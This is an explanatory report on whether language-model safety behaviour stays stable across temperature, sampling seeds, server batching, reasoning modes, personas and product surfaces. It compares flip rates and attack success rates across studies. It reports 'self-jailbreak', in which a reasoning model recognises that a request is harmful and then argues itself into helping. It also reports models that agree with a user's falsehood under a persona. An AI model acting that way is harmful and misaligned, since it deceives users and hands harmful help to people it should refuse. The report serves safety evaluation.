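# Whether AI safety behaviour holds across modes, personas and sampling settings

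## What are a model's settings, and which safety properties might depend on them?

A large language model is a computer program that writes by predicting one small piece of text after another. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic give their models extra training to turn down dangerous requests, avoid helping with harm and tell the truth. They and outside researchers then test how well that training worked. Using a trained model also involves choosing how much randomness goes into the text, whether the model reasons before it answers, what background instructions it gets, and which app or interface it sits behind. A configuration is one full combination of these choices. Safety tests usually cover a handful of configurations, but people use the model in many more, so test results apply to everyday use only as far as safety behaviour carries over from the tested configurations to the others.

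Suppose someone who claims to be a nurse asks the same model three times how much of a common painkiller is a dangerous overdose. The first request goes through the bare developer interface (the API), with no background instructions. The second goes through a hospital reference tool whose instructions tell the model to trust what users say about their jobs. The third goes through a companionship app, where the model plays a cheerful friend and answers immediately, without reasoning. A full clinical answer is probably right in the hospital tool and could be a terrible mistake in the companionship app. The nurse example comes from Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its Claude models to behave. In its version, no business has indicated how far to trust users, and the model has no way to check the nurse's claim. Anthropic calls the question of how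 much latitude to give users "a difficult one".

Some differences between a model's answers in different configurations are intended. A difference is a fault when its cause has nothing to do with who is asking or why, for instance when a random draw came out differently. For some requests, no configuration should change the answer. Anthropic wants Claude to refuse sexual material involving minors even when a business gives a legitimate-sounding reason for it, and OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* puts hard safety boundaries ahead of a user's request for help making a bomb. Such requests make the cleanest test because any change from refusing to helping is an error.

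### Where each setting acts

A model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given all the text so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. A sampling step picks one, the program adds it to the text, and the process repeats. This loop has no separate step for refusing. The model refuses when the early tokens of its response are "I can't help with that" rather than "Here are the steps". Anything that changes the probabilities or which token is picked could therefore change whether the model refuses.

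Temperature rescales the model's scores before the program picks a token. A low temperature concentrates the probability on the most likely tokens, and a high one spreads it towards unlikely tokens. If, at temperature 1, the model gives 90% to a token that opens a refusal and 10% to "Sure", about one run in ten starts with "Sure". The rest of that answer may well comply with the request, because every later token depends on the earlier ones. At temperature 0 the program always takes the most probable token, so every run should open with the refusal.

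The seed is the number that fixes the random draws. The same seed at the same temperature should reproduce the same answer, but in practice it doesn't always. Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, ran four open-weight models (ones anybody can download) at temperature 0 with five different seeds. Between 5% and 12% of harmful prompts, depending on the model, still got different safety labels. Larsen attributes this to tiny calculation differences in the graphics chips and to noise in the labelling.

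The reasoning toggle changes what text precedes the answer. With reasoning on, the model first writes a reasoning trace, which affects the probability of every token in the answer. *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that developers typically implement the toggle by putting a control token in the prompt and training the model on examples of both modes. When the researchers gave a competition geometry problem to Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, it gave the correct answer, 113, with reasoning on and a wrong answer, 51, with reasoning off.

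A model can still reason with the toggle off, though. In the answer that ended in 51, the model wrote "Wait" and corrected itself in the visible text. Across three Qwen3 models and three maths and science benchmarks, a second model used as a checker flagged such reasoning in 92% to 100% of the answers written with the toggle off. A refusal is much shorter than a geometry solution and may leave less room for this, but a safety comparison between "on" and "off" could really be comparing a lot of reasoning with a little.

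Reasoning effort is a graded version of the same idea. Anthropic's *Effort* lists five levels, from low to max, and describes the setting as "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget". At the lower levels, Claude can skip reasoning entirely on simpler problems, so a model with reasoning turned on may not have used it for a particular request. Claude Opus 5 runs at high effort by default and Claude Opus 5.5 at medium, so a tester who swaps one for the other without setting the effort level changes both the model and the effort.

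The system prompt is a block of instructions that the model reads before the user's messages. Like all text in the conversation, it affects the model's output probabilities, but it has extra authority. In OpenAI's API, system and developer instructions take precedence over the user's, according to the reference page *Create a model response*. A persona is a character, role or personality that the model is told to adopt, usually in the system prompt. It can be just a name and a tone of voice, or a whole biography with opinions.

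The surface is the product through which a person reaches the model, such as a consumer app or the API. Apps have their own system prompts. Lawfare, a law and security outlet, notes that these can change rapidly, and that Anthropic publishes its prompts while other labs keep theirs private. A surface can also add filters or use a different model. Anthropic says that when its safeguards block a request, a fallback model may answer instead, currently Opus 5 for biology and chemistry and Opus 4.8 for offensive cybersecurity techniques. On the API, this fallback is optional for Claude Fable 5.2, the company's strongest generally available model, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*. The same blocked request could therefore end in a refusal in one product and an answer from an older model in another, even though both products use the name "Fable 5.2".

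### Who controls them

Three parties shape a model's configuration. The developer trains the model and decides which settings exist. The operator builds a product on it, typically through the API, and writes the system prompt. (OpenAI's documents call the operator the developer.) The user types the messages. Anthropic lets operators assign a persona, restrict Claude to their own line of business, or widen its defaults, for example to allow violence in fiction, within limits that Anthropic sets. Operators can pass some of that freedom on to users. Under OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the model was similarly supposed to obey operators and users except in categories that require a refusal or a "safe completion", an answer that leaves out the dangerous part.

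Users of an app can generally change only the settings that the operator shows them, although they can also describe a persona in an ordinary message. Operators have more control, but less than they used to. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells them to remove the temperature setting from any request that uses reasoning, and two of the models it covers always use reasoning. Anthropic's *Thinking* lists several Claude models whose reasoning nobody outside the company can turn off. Older and smaller models have fewer restrictions, and Anthropic's *Release notes* from November 2026 still mention requests to Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a non-default temperature.

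| Model | Can the operator change the temperature? | Can the operator switch reasoning off? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | No | No |
| GPT-6 Astra | No | No |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | No | No |
| GPT-6 Luna | Only with reasoning off | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Yes | Yes |

When a developer locks a setting such as temperature, the model still runs at a value the developer chose, and two runs of the same request may still differ. Outsiders can no longer vary the setting and observe the effect, so independent experiments on temperature have to use open-weight models or commercial models that still expose the control.

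### From responses to a rate

Four properties recur in this research and are easy to confuse. *Refusal* means that the model declines the request. *Harmlessness* means that the response gives no help with the harm. The two usually occur together, but a model can decline politely and then reveal part of the harmful instructions, or it can discuss chemical safety without refusing and without helping anyone build anything. The harmless response rate is the share of harmful requests to which the response gives no help with the harm. Conversely, the attack success rate is the share of harmful or adversarial requests that obtain a harmful answer.

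The *over-refusal rate* is the share of benign requests that the model refuses. Without it, the other numbers are easy to game, since a model that refuses everything has a perfect harmless response rate but is useless. Anthropic treats the risks of overcaution as "just as real" as those of harm. If a setting raises the harmless response rate, the over-refusal rate helps to show whether the model got better at telling harmful requests from benign ones or just refuses more often.

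*Honesty* means sincerely asserting only what the model has reason to believe is true. It differs from accuracy, because a model that has learned the wrong date for a battle can state that date honestly. But a model that gives the right date in a neutral setting and then agrees with a user's wrong date under a "supportive friend" persona is being dishonest, or at least seems to be. Fiction complicates this, because a character's false lines in a story the user asked for aren't lies to the user.

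Researchers measure these properties by running the model on a benchmark, which is a fixed list of prompts, and passing the responses to a judge, which is a model or classifier that labels each response according to written rules. Larsen used 876 harmful prompts from two public benchmarks and had the judge label every response as refusal, partial compliance (limited information with caveats) or full compliance. The resulting safety rate depends heavily on which labels count as safe. One request for copyrighted text, run 20 times under different temperatures and seeds, got 2 refusals, 11 partial answers and 7 full ones. The model was therefore safe 10% of the time on that prompt if only refusals count as safe, and 65% of the time if partial answers count too. The rate also depends on the judge's labels, which are sometimes wrong.

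### Four ways for safety to hold

"The model's safety holds across configurations" could mean at least four different things.

Safety *holds on average* if the overall rate stays the same: 80% harmless responses in one configuration, 80% in the other. This is what most headline numbers can show. Safety *holds prompt by prompt* if each individual request gets the same decision in both. The usual measure is the flip rate, the share of prompts whose safety label changes between runs or configurations. Here are ten invented harmful prompts, run once in each of two configurations:

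| Prompt | Configuration A | Configuration B | Same decision? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Refuses | Refuses | Yes |
| 2 | Refuses | Complies | No |
| 3 | Refuses | Refuses | Yes |
| 4 | Complies | Refuses | No |
| 5 | Refuses | Refuses | Yes |
| 6 | Refuses | Refuses | Yes |
| 7 | Refuses | Complies | No |
| 8 | Refuses | Refuses | Yes |
| 9 | Complies | Refuses | No |
| 10 | Refuses | Refuses | Yes |
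| Refusals | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

The average refusal rate stayed at 80%, but four of the ten decisions changed. A person with bad intentions who can use both configurations gets help with four of the requests, twice as many as with either one alone.

Four is also the most that could have changed here. If a share *h* of prompts gets a harmful answer in each of two configurations, and *h* is no more than half, the flip rate between them can be anything from 0 to 2*h*. For example, a model that gives harmful answers to 1% of prompts in both configurations can differ on at most 2% of its decisions. The gap between the two meanings is widest for models with middling safety and on borderline requests.

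Real data show the same kind of gap. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model from Meta, refused 83.1% of the time in Larsen's tests, but 32% of the prompts changed label at least once over 20 runs. The 32% figure can overstate the instability, because a prompt has many chances to change label in 20 runs. Fewer than 16 of the 20 runs agreed for only 14.3% of the prompts.

Randomness can also make a setting seem to matter when it doesn't. If a model refuses a prompt half the time in both configuration A and configuration B, a single run in each will give different results half the time. To attribute a difference to the setting, evaluators have to run the prompt repeatedly in each configuration and compare how often the model refuses.

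Safety *holds in rank* if models, or personas, stay in the same order from safest to least safe when settings change. For example, if adding a persona lowers one model's rate of harmless responses from 95% to 75% and its competitor's from 90% to 70%, the first model is still the safer of the two. A buyer comparing them would still choose correctly, but one who relied on the 95% figure would overestimate the model's rate with the persona by 20 percentage points.

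Finally, safety *holds at worst* if the weakest configuration stays above some threshold, for example 90% harmless responses. This meaning is probably the closest to what a developer needs before a release. It's also the hardest to establish, because the minimum covers only the configurations tested, and testing more of them can only lower it or leave it unchanged.

Some of these properties imply others. If a model makes the same decision on each prompt under every setting, its average doesn't change, and if this is true of every model in a comparison, their ranking doesn't change either. But a model that helps with the same half of harmful requests under every setting is perfectly consistent on each prompt and still fails any sensible threshold.

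## Does temperature or random sampling change whether a model refuses?

Temperature and random sampling probably don't change whether a model refuses most harmful requests. A model that refuses a clearly harmful request on one run will usually refuse it on the next, at any ordinary temperature, and its overall refusal rate tends to move by only a few percentage points. But the same model will refuse a minority of requests on one run and help with them on another, and higher temperatures make such requests more common. They mostly don't matter for comparing two models, but they do for finding out whether a model will ever give a harmful answer.

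### From a temperature to a chance of complying

Before each sampling step, the model gives every possible next token *i* a score zᵢ. The temperature T turns the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ(T) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

The sum runs over all possible tokens, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. A T below 1 widens the gaps between the scores, and a T above 1 narrows them. The formula can't be used at temperature 0 because it would divide by zero, so temperature 0 instead means always taking the highest-scoring token, which researchers call greedy decoding.

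Now simplify a lot. Suppose the model can open its response in only two ways, with a refusal or with "Sure", and the opening settles everything that follows. At temperature 1 it has a 2% chance of opening with "Sure", so the odds of complying are 1 to 49. With two options, the formula amounts to raising those odds to the power 1/T. At temperature 0.5 they become 1 to 2,401, and at temperature 2 they become 1 to 7. The last column of this table does the same for a request that the model usually helps with:

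| Temperature | Chance of complying, usually refused request | Chance of complying, usually answered request |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.04% | 94% |
| 1 | 2% | 80% |
| 2 | 12.5% | 67% |

A higher temperature moves the model's chance of helping with each request towards 50%, which increases it for the first request and reduces it for the second. Raising the temperature therefore doesn't in itself favour harmful answers. But if a model already refuses nearly all harmful requests, most of the changes a higher temperature can cause on those requests are from refusing to helping.

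Real models choose each token from many thousands, and temperature affects every choice. A response can open with "Sure" and still turn into a refusal, and at high temperatures the text may stop making sense. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) sampled responses at temperature 2, well above the usual range. On prompts that the models refused under greedy decoding, 43% of the samples diverged from the greedy response within the first four tokens, but about half of those still opened with a refusal in different words. On prompts that the models answered harmlessly under greedy decoding, only 0.72% to 1.40% of the samples were harmful.

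A small chance per run also adds up over many runs. If each run has a chance *p* of producing a harmful answer, and the runs are independent, the chance of at least one harmful answer in *k* runs is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

With p = 2% and k = 10, the probability is about 18%. The result is the same whether one person sends the request ten times or ten people send it once each.

Much smaller chances of a harmful answer matter when a product has many users. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) sampled 10,000 answers at temperature 1 to each of 313 plainly worded harmful requests. Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it answered each once with greedy decoding, and gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them over 10,000 samples. Depending on the model, 10,000 samples produced harmful answers to between 6 and 60 times as many requests as a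 single greedy answer did. This is roughly what to expect from very rare failures, since a request with a one-in-10,000 chance of a harmful answer has a 63% chance of producing at least one in 10,000 runs. A test with only a handful of runs per prompt would almost certainly miss a failure that rare.

### Twenty runs of each request

The most detailed study of flips at ordinary temperatures is Larsen's, first posted in December 2025 and revised in October 2026. It tested four models with between 7 and 12 billion parameters on 876 harmful prompts, without a system prompt. Each model responded to each prompt 20 times, with five seeds at each of four temperatures from 0 to 1, for a total of 70,080 responses.

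Larsen scores each prompt with a Safety Stability Index, the count of the most common label divided by the number of runs. A prompt that gets "refusal" all 20 times scores 1. The copyright request described earlier, with 11 partial answers out of 20, scores 0.55. Larsen calls a prompt unstable if it scores below 0.8, but admits this threshold is somewhat arbitrary.

Each of the first four columns of figures below gives the share of prompts whose label changed across the five seeds at one temperature. The next column gives the flip rate over all 20 runs.

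| Model | Temp. 0 | Temp. 0.3 | Temp. 0.7 | Temp. 1 | All 20 runs | Unstable prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.9% | 9.9% | 11.3% | 12.6% | 18.4% | 6.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1% | 12.7% | 17.2% | 23.6% | 27.3% | 10.4% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 12.0% | 17.6% | 18.6% | 18.4% | 27.7% | 11.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 9.2% | 15.4% | 20.1% | 22.8% | 26.3% | 12.0% |

(Llama's 27.3% is lower than the 32% that Larsen got from a different judge for the same responses.)

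Flips become more common as the temperature rises, from an average of 7.8% of prompts at temperature 0 to 19.4% at temperature 1. For Gemma 3 and Qwen 3, most of the increase comes between 0 and 0.3. The stability index falls much less, from 0.977 to 0.942 on average, and Larsen describes the effect of temperature on it as small but highly significant. The two measures differ because one label out of five that differs from the rest is enough to count as a flip.

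A prompt counts as flipped even if its responses only move to or from a partial answer. This is one reason not to read the 18% to 28% flip rates as the share of harmful requests a model will help with on an unlucky run. When Larsen merged partial answers with refusals, the average flip rate across all four models fell from 24.9% to 11.4%, which is the share of prompts that got full help at least once and something less at least once. Merging partial answers with full compliance instead gave 17.8%.

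Larsen sorted the prompts by keyword and found 112 about copyrighted material, such as requests for passages from a book. Of these, 89% were unstable, compared with 22% of hacking prompts, 20% of misinformation prompts and none of the 15 self-harm prompts. Quoting a passage from a book isn't obviously harmful, so it's not very surprising that small models are inconsistent about it. Much of the instability is on prompts where the rule is unclear, and a flip there is less alarming than a flip on a bomb recipe. The 22% instability rate on hacking prompts is more concerning.

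Oddly, full compliance was lowest at temperature 1, at 3.0% of responses. Larsen suspects that higher temperatures produced less coherent text that didn't properly engage with the request. The two-option example offers another possible explanation, since raising the temperature also makes the model less likely to help with requests it usually helps with. A tester who looked only at the compliance rate would have called temperature 1 the safest setting, even though the model's decisions were least stable there.

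### Why the average barely moves

Older evidence had suggested that sampling hardly matters. Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *SORRY-Bench*, tested 56 models on 440 unsafe instructions, mostly with one response each at temperature 0.7. To check whether chance had affected the results, they ran 26 open-weight models three times and found that the share of instructions each model fulfilled varied little between runs. They also ran six models again with greedy decoding:

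| Model | Fulfilled at temp. 0.7 | Fulfilled at temp. 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 22% | 23% |
| Llama 3 70B | 35% | 36% |
| Gemma 7B | 18% | 21% |
| Vicuna 7B | 32% | 37% |
| Mistral 7B | 67% | 65% |
| OpenChat 3.5 | 68% | 65% |

The changes are small, between one and five points, and are the reverse of what the two-option example would suggest. Models that usually refused fulfilled slightly more requests at temperature 0, and models that usually helped fulfilled slightly fewer. I wouldn't base a theory on differences this small, but they show that the two-option example is a poor guide to a whole benchmark. Xie and colleagues warn that no single temperature captures a model's safety, and say that testers should ideally cover a range.

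A much larger test on commercial models supports the same conclusion. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave 16 models from five companies 315 prompts in ten languages, ten times per configuration. The configurations differ only in temperature, which ranges from 0.4 to 1.3, and top-p, which limits sampling to the most probable tokens. Both settings change together, so the study can't isolate the effect of either.

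The choice of model affected the attack success rate far more than the sampling configuration did. The rate varied by 0.26 to 2.51 percentage points across configurations of a single model, but ranged from 2.3% to 28.1% over the whole study. When Zhang and colleagues estimated safety from one standard configuration per model, they got almost the same ranking of models as from all 61 configurations. They write that higher-temperature configurations consistently had higher attack success rates, but the lowest rate in the study came from Claude 3 Haiku at temperature 1.0.

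Agreement on individual decisions was weaker. Zhang and colleagues measured it with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when configurations agree no more than chance would predict and 1 when they agree perfectly. It ranged from 0.48 to 0.76, with a median of 0.59. Claude 3 Haiku's average moved by only 0.26 points, but its kappa was 0.53. If two configurations each gave harmful answers to 2.5% of requests, a kappa of 0.53 would mean that they disagreed on about 2.3% of all requests, and that only a little over half of the requests that got a harmful answer in one also got one in the other. Some of that disagreement would also occur between two runs of the same configuration.

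Larsen's flips are consistent with the steady averages, much as in the earlier table of ten prompts, and chance alone can produce this pattern. If a model always refuses 900 of 1,000 harmful prompts and refuses each of the other 100 half the time, about 50 will change label between two runs, but the changes in the two directions roughly cancel and the overall refusal rate will typically differ by less than one percentage point. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) reports that between 1.0% and 4.3% of verdicts flipped when greedy runs were repeated, and that the flips very nearly cancelled.

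An average also doesn't show how a model's failures are spread over the prompts, which matters a lot for the repeated-sampling formula. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) tested Qwen 2.5 7B on 313 harmful requests without a safety prompt, first 5 times each and then up to 25. The failure rate per response stayed at about 6%, while the number of requests with at least one failure rose from 36 to 57.

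Of the 313 requests, 57 failed at least once in 25 runs, and the average failure rate was 6%. If the same requests had failed every time, there would have been about 19 of them, however many runs the testers did. If every request had the same 6% chance of failing on each run, the formula predicts that about 250 would have failed at least once. The real figure is much closer to the first, which means a fairly small group of requests accounted for the failures. Applying a model's average failure rate to every request would therefore badly overstate how many eventually fail.

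Both studies also include models that were consistent without being especially safe. Gemma 3 had the most stable decisions in Larsen's study and the lowest refusal rate, at 78.5%. In Zhang and colleagues' study, a non-reasoning version of Grok 4.1 Fast had both the highest agreement between configurations and the highest attack success rate, and it failed on many of the same prompts each time.

### When the user changed nothing

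The models Larsen tested often worded their responses differently between runs, even at temperature 0. Llama 3.1 8B produced identical text with all five seeds for 73.4% of prompts, and Qwen 2.5 7B did so for only 17.6%. Most of this variation between runs probably comes from how servers run the models.

A server processes several requests together in a batch to use a graphics chip efficiently. The batch size can change the order in which the chip adds up long lists of numbers. Because the chip rounds as it goes, a different order can give a very slightly different total. This usually doesn't change the response. But when two tokens have almost equal scores, the rounding can determine which one is chosen, and the rest of the response then follows from a different word. A user could therefore get a different answer because the server was busier.

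Kadadekar (2026), in *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, measured how often different batch conditions change a refusal. Three small models (1 to 3 billion parameters) answered the same prompts at temperature 0 under each condition. Automated scoring found that 0.51% of safety labels changed, compared with 0.14% of labels on ordinary knowledge and reasoning questions. But Kadadekar read 63 of the changed cases and judged only 17 to be real changes in behaviour. Many of the others were reworded refusals. This lowers the estimate to about 0.16%, or one in 600, although it rests on one reader's judgement.

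Across 15 models, the flip rate ranged from zero to 2.39%, and safety labels were no more likely to flip than the others. The models whose text changed most often also tended to have the most safety flips, so operators can use text changes as an easy warning sign. Flips from helping to refusing outnumbered flips from refusing to helping by 159 to 81. In another experiment, which varied the other requests in the batch, 28 of 31 flips went in the unsafe direction. This imbalance looks worrying but is uncertain, because 31 is a small number and Kadadekar could confirm that the requests had shared a batch in only 22.1% of cases. The experiment found no overall effect, but it could only have detected one of 4.7 percentage points or more.

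The best evidence that batching causes the flips is Kadadekar's rerun of 55 cases that had changed before. On the standard software, 22 changed again. With chip routines that keep the calculation the same at every batch size, none changed, and all the text was identical. These routines worked for three small models on one type of chip. They remove the accidental flips at temperature 0, but they wouldn't stop the random draws at higher temperatures.

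### How many runs are enough?

Larsen also estimated how many runs a tester needs, using Llama 3.1 8B. The paper compares the majority label from a few runs with the majority label from all of them, which it calls the "ground truth". At temperature 0, a single run matched for 98.7% of prompts. At 0.3, three runs matched for 97.4%. At 0.7 and 1, three runs reached only 96.0% and 94.8%, so Larsen recommends more than three at those temperatures. Five runs match perfectly, but only because five was the full set. For testers who mix temperatures the recommendation is ten runs, which matched for 97.8% of prompts. (The paper's conclusion still gives a flat minimum of three.)

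The "ground truth" here is what the model usually does. It doesn't establish whether the label is correct, and it leaves out rare failures by design. If a prompt gets a harmful answer in 2 runs out of 20, its majority label is "refusal", and a tester who ran it three times and saw three refusals would be counted as correct, despite having missed that the model sometimes helps. If a prompt has a 2% chance of a harmful answer per run, ten runs will produce no harmful answer 82% of the time, and a tester needs 149 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

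Studies that estimate failure probabilities rather than majority labels call for more runs. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) reports harmful responses at every temperature tested and concludes that three runs or fewer understate the risk. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) reports that estimates settle after about 20 to 50 runs per prompt. That seems reasonable for prompts that fail fairly often, but a prompt with a 2% failure rate has a 36% chance of producing no failures in 50 runs, in which case its estimate would settle at zero.

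For high-stakes decisions, Larsen suggests that a product could run the model several times and use the majority answer. Voting is a bit like lowering the temperature because it strengthens whatever the model already tends to do. If the model helps with a request 2% of the time, it would almost never help under voting, but if it helps 60% of the time, voting would make it help even more often.

A medical study shows that voting helps little when the errors aren't random. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (Wind, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) compared one greedy answer with a majority vote, usually over 20 samples, for eight models on 200 multiple-choice radiology questions. When the models had only the question and the options, voting reduced high-risk errors (wrong answers that could lead to serious mismanagement of a patient) from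 9.4% to 9.1%. When they also had retrieved reference material, it reduced them from 7.4% to 6.9%. The rate of unsafe answers, a stricter category, never changed by more than 0.1 points.

The likely reason is that the models kept choosing the same wrong option. Wind and colleagues scored how consistently each of the 34 models picked its answer over repeated samples, with 100 meaning the same option every time. Without any reference material, the average was 94.9 for correct answers and 87.8 for high-risk errors. Voting does little to correct an error that a model makes in most of its samples. These were factual errors, not refusals. Refusals of borderline requests may well be more random, so voting might help more there.

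### Frontier models

Most of this evidence comes from small open-weight models, and the commercial models Zhang and colleagues tested were mainly the cheaper, faster versions. Larger models could be more consistent in whether they refuse, or different requests could be borderline for them.

For *RefusalBench* (2026), Weidener, Brkić and colleagues wrote 15 biology prompts that any well-aligned model should refuse. In May 2026, they gave each prompt five times to each of 19 frontier models at temperature 0.7. Seven models refused all 75 times: four Claude models, GPT-5.5, Kimi K2.6 and Grok 4.20. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 72 times, while DeepSeek V3.2 and Mistral Large 3 refused once each.

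Random sampling made no visible difference to how several of the strongest models of the time handled clear-cut requests. I'd be careful with the perfect scores, though. All of the Claude refusals came from a content filter around the model, so they are weak evidence of how steady the model itself would have been. Also, 75 runs can't rule out rare failures, since a model with a 2% chance of failing on each run would still get a perfect score about 22% of the time.

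The middling scores are ambiguous in another way. Qwen3 Next 80B refused 36 times out of 75, but the total alone doesn't show whether it consistently refused about half the prompts or refused each prompt about half the time.

Weidener and colleagues used a single temperature, so their results cover repeated runs, not the effect of temperature. Some newer models, such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, have a locked temperature, so outside testers can only do repeated runs.

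## Does switching reasoning on make a model safer?

Switching reasoning on makes some models safer and others less safe. It halved the success rate of multi-turn attacks on one commercial model, but increased the rate of harmful answers from three open-weight models. A lower rate of harmful answers doesn't prove an improvement, because the model may be refusing more requests in general, including harmless ones. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (Ri, Panigrahi and Arora, 2026) tested four open-weight models on both harmful and benign requests, and none clearly got better at both.

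### One model, two modes

A hybrid reasoning model uses the same weights, the numbers set by training, whether reasoning is on or off. Switching modes changes only the text the model reads, usually through a control token in the prompt. When reasoning is off, the part of the response reserved for the reasoning trace stays empty.

The two modes still overlap. Wang and colleagues found reasoning in nearly all "off" answers to maths and science questions. They also found that, on competition maths problems, Qwen3-8B wrote about 11,400 tokens per answer with reasoning on and 4,100 with it off. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an older model of similar size without a reasoning mode, wrote about 1,700.

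To find out why a model writes extra text with reasoning off, researchers trained three versions of one base model, one on reasoning examples only, one on direct answers only, and one on a mixture. On the MATH500 set of maths problems, the mixed version with reasoning off averaged 2,971 tokens per answer, and the direct-answer version averaged 430. Words such as "wait" and "hmm" appeared more than 64,000 times in the mixed version's answers and never in the direct-answer version's. On a harder set of problems, the two versions were much closer, at 854 and 583 tokens, and only one such word appeared. How much reasoning appears in the "off" mode therefore depends on the questions as well as the training.

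Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Path-Lock Expert*, argue that the leak happens partly because both modes share the same weights, so training a model to reason at length also changes its direct answers. They gave each mode its own copy of the model's feed-forward layers, which process each token separately, and kept the rest shared. In a version of Qwen3-4B, direct answers then averaged 0.35 reflective words, compared with 6.01 after ordinary training on the same examples. They were also shorter and more accurate, which fits the explanation. None of these experiments used harmful requests, so they don't measure how much a model reasons before refusing with the toggle off.

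### Why reasoning could help or backfire

A model that answers directly has to start refusing or helping within its first few words. With a reasoning trace, it can first infer what the user wants, recall the relevant rule and check its planned answer against that rule. OpenAI researchers built on this idea with deliberative alignment, a training method that teaches a model to reason about written safety rules before answering. Reasoning should be especially useful for disguised requests, whose harm becomes clear only after some thought. It could also reduce over-refusal, for example by helping the model recognize that "how do I kill a Python process?" is about software.

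But a model can also reason its way out of a refusal. Mao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Outthink Their Safety*, call this self-jailbreak, where the model recognises in its reasoning trace that a request is harmful, then finds a reason to help anyway. In their illustration, a model recognises the danger in a question about building a bomb, then speculates that the user could be a student.

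Researchers used another model to check whether the reasoning behind unsafe answers showed recognition of the risk. Self-jailbreak, in which a model answers unsafely despite recognising the risk, accounted for nearly 80% of the unsafe cases they analysed, and for 93.7% of those from DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model. In each of five models, 57% to 59% of self-jailbreaks treated adding a warning as enough, and 37% to 41% reinterpreted the user's purpose as benign. The few others involved faulty logic, often in response to a convoluted prompt.

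These figures cover only what the traces contain, so they don't establish that reasoning caused the harmful answers. A model that writes "this is dangerous, but the user could be a student" and then complies might also have complied with reasoning switched off. Testing this requires giving the same model the same requests in both modes.

### The same model in both modes

Mao and colleagues tested three sizes of Qwen3 with reasoning on and off, using 2,000 harmful requests from WildJailbreak, a public benchmark known for requests wrapped in stories and pretexts. Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, judged the final answers.

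*Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026) reports the opposite result for a commercial model. Conley and Chang, who work at the networking and security company Cisco, tested 15 models, including xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast with and without reasoning. They gave each model 2,006 single prompts and also ran multi-turn attacks, in which the attacker reacts to the model's replies and tries again.

The table shows the share of requests or attacks that obtained a harmful answer.

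| Model | Test | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | WildJailbreak | 35.4% | 41.4% |
| Qwen3 14B | WildJailbreak | 32.3% | 35.6% |
| Qwen3 32B | WildJailbreak | 30.9% | 41.5% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | Single prompts | 34.15% | 23.98% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | Multi-turn attacks | 88.30% | 43.47% |

With 2,000 requests per mode, chance could easily produce a difference of up to about three points. The 14B model's increase is barely larger than that, but the 32B model's increase of 10.6 points is much larger. The largest model was the safest of the three with reasoning off and marginally the least safe with it on.

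Each version of Grok faced only about 100 multi-turn conversations, with several attacks in each, but even 100 independent observations would be enough to rule out chance as the explanation for a 45-point drop. Cisco says in its summary of the study that both sides of the comparison used the same model, test software and prompt bank. The conversations still differed, because an attacker who reacts to the model's replies will write different messages to each version.

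It isn't clear how much of the drop is a real improvement. The prompts were all attacks, so the test didn't measure whether the reasoning version also refused more benign requests. The reasoning version was also still the third most vulnerable of the 15 models to multi-turn attacks. The non-reasoning version's weakness is easier to believe, because Zhang and colleagues' study of sampling settings also found the highest attack success rate in a non-reasoning version of Grok 4.1 Fast.

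A third comparison found effects in both directions within one family of models. For Gao, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SafeRBench*, the starting point was a set of 1,128 harmful requests, balanced across six topics and three levels of severity. They tested Qwen3 models of several sizes in both modes and measured how risky the answers were, how easily someone could act on them, and how often the model refused:

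- In the smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, reasoning made the answers riskier.
- In the mid-sized models, it made them less risky and harder to act on, and refusals became more common.
- In the largest, with 235 billion parameters, it made the answers riskier again.

Gao and colleagues attribute the last result to an "always-help" tendency, in which a capable model treats a harmful request as if it had a legitimate purpose. That describes the behaviour but doesn't explain why it should appear at that size. The pattern also has only one model at each end, and those two models could differ from the others in more than size. The results are better evidence that the effect of reasoning varies within a family than that it follows a curve with model size.

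It also seems to contradict Mao and colleagues' finding that three Qwen3 models, which all fall between the two extremes, became less safe with reasoning on.

### Where the disagreement could come from

The answer may depend partly on what the judges count. Mao and colleagues reported that Qwen3-8B gave harmful answers to 41.4% of their WildJailbreak requests with reasoning on. Ri and colleagues reported an attack success rate of 85.7% for the same model, also with reasoning on and also on 2,000 WildJailbreak requests. The two samples may not contain exactly the same requests, but that is unlikely to double the rate. A more likely cause is that Ri and colleagues counted every answer that wasn't a refusal, while Mao and colleagues used Llama Guard to check for harmful content. If a model responded to a sinister request with a harmless story, Ri and colleagues would count it as a successful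 attack, but Llama Guard should classify it as safe.

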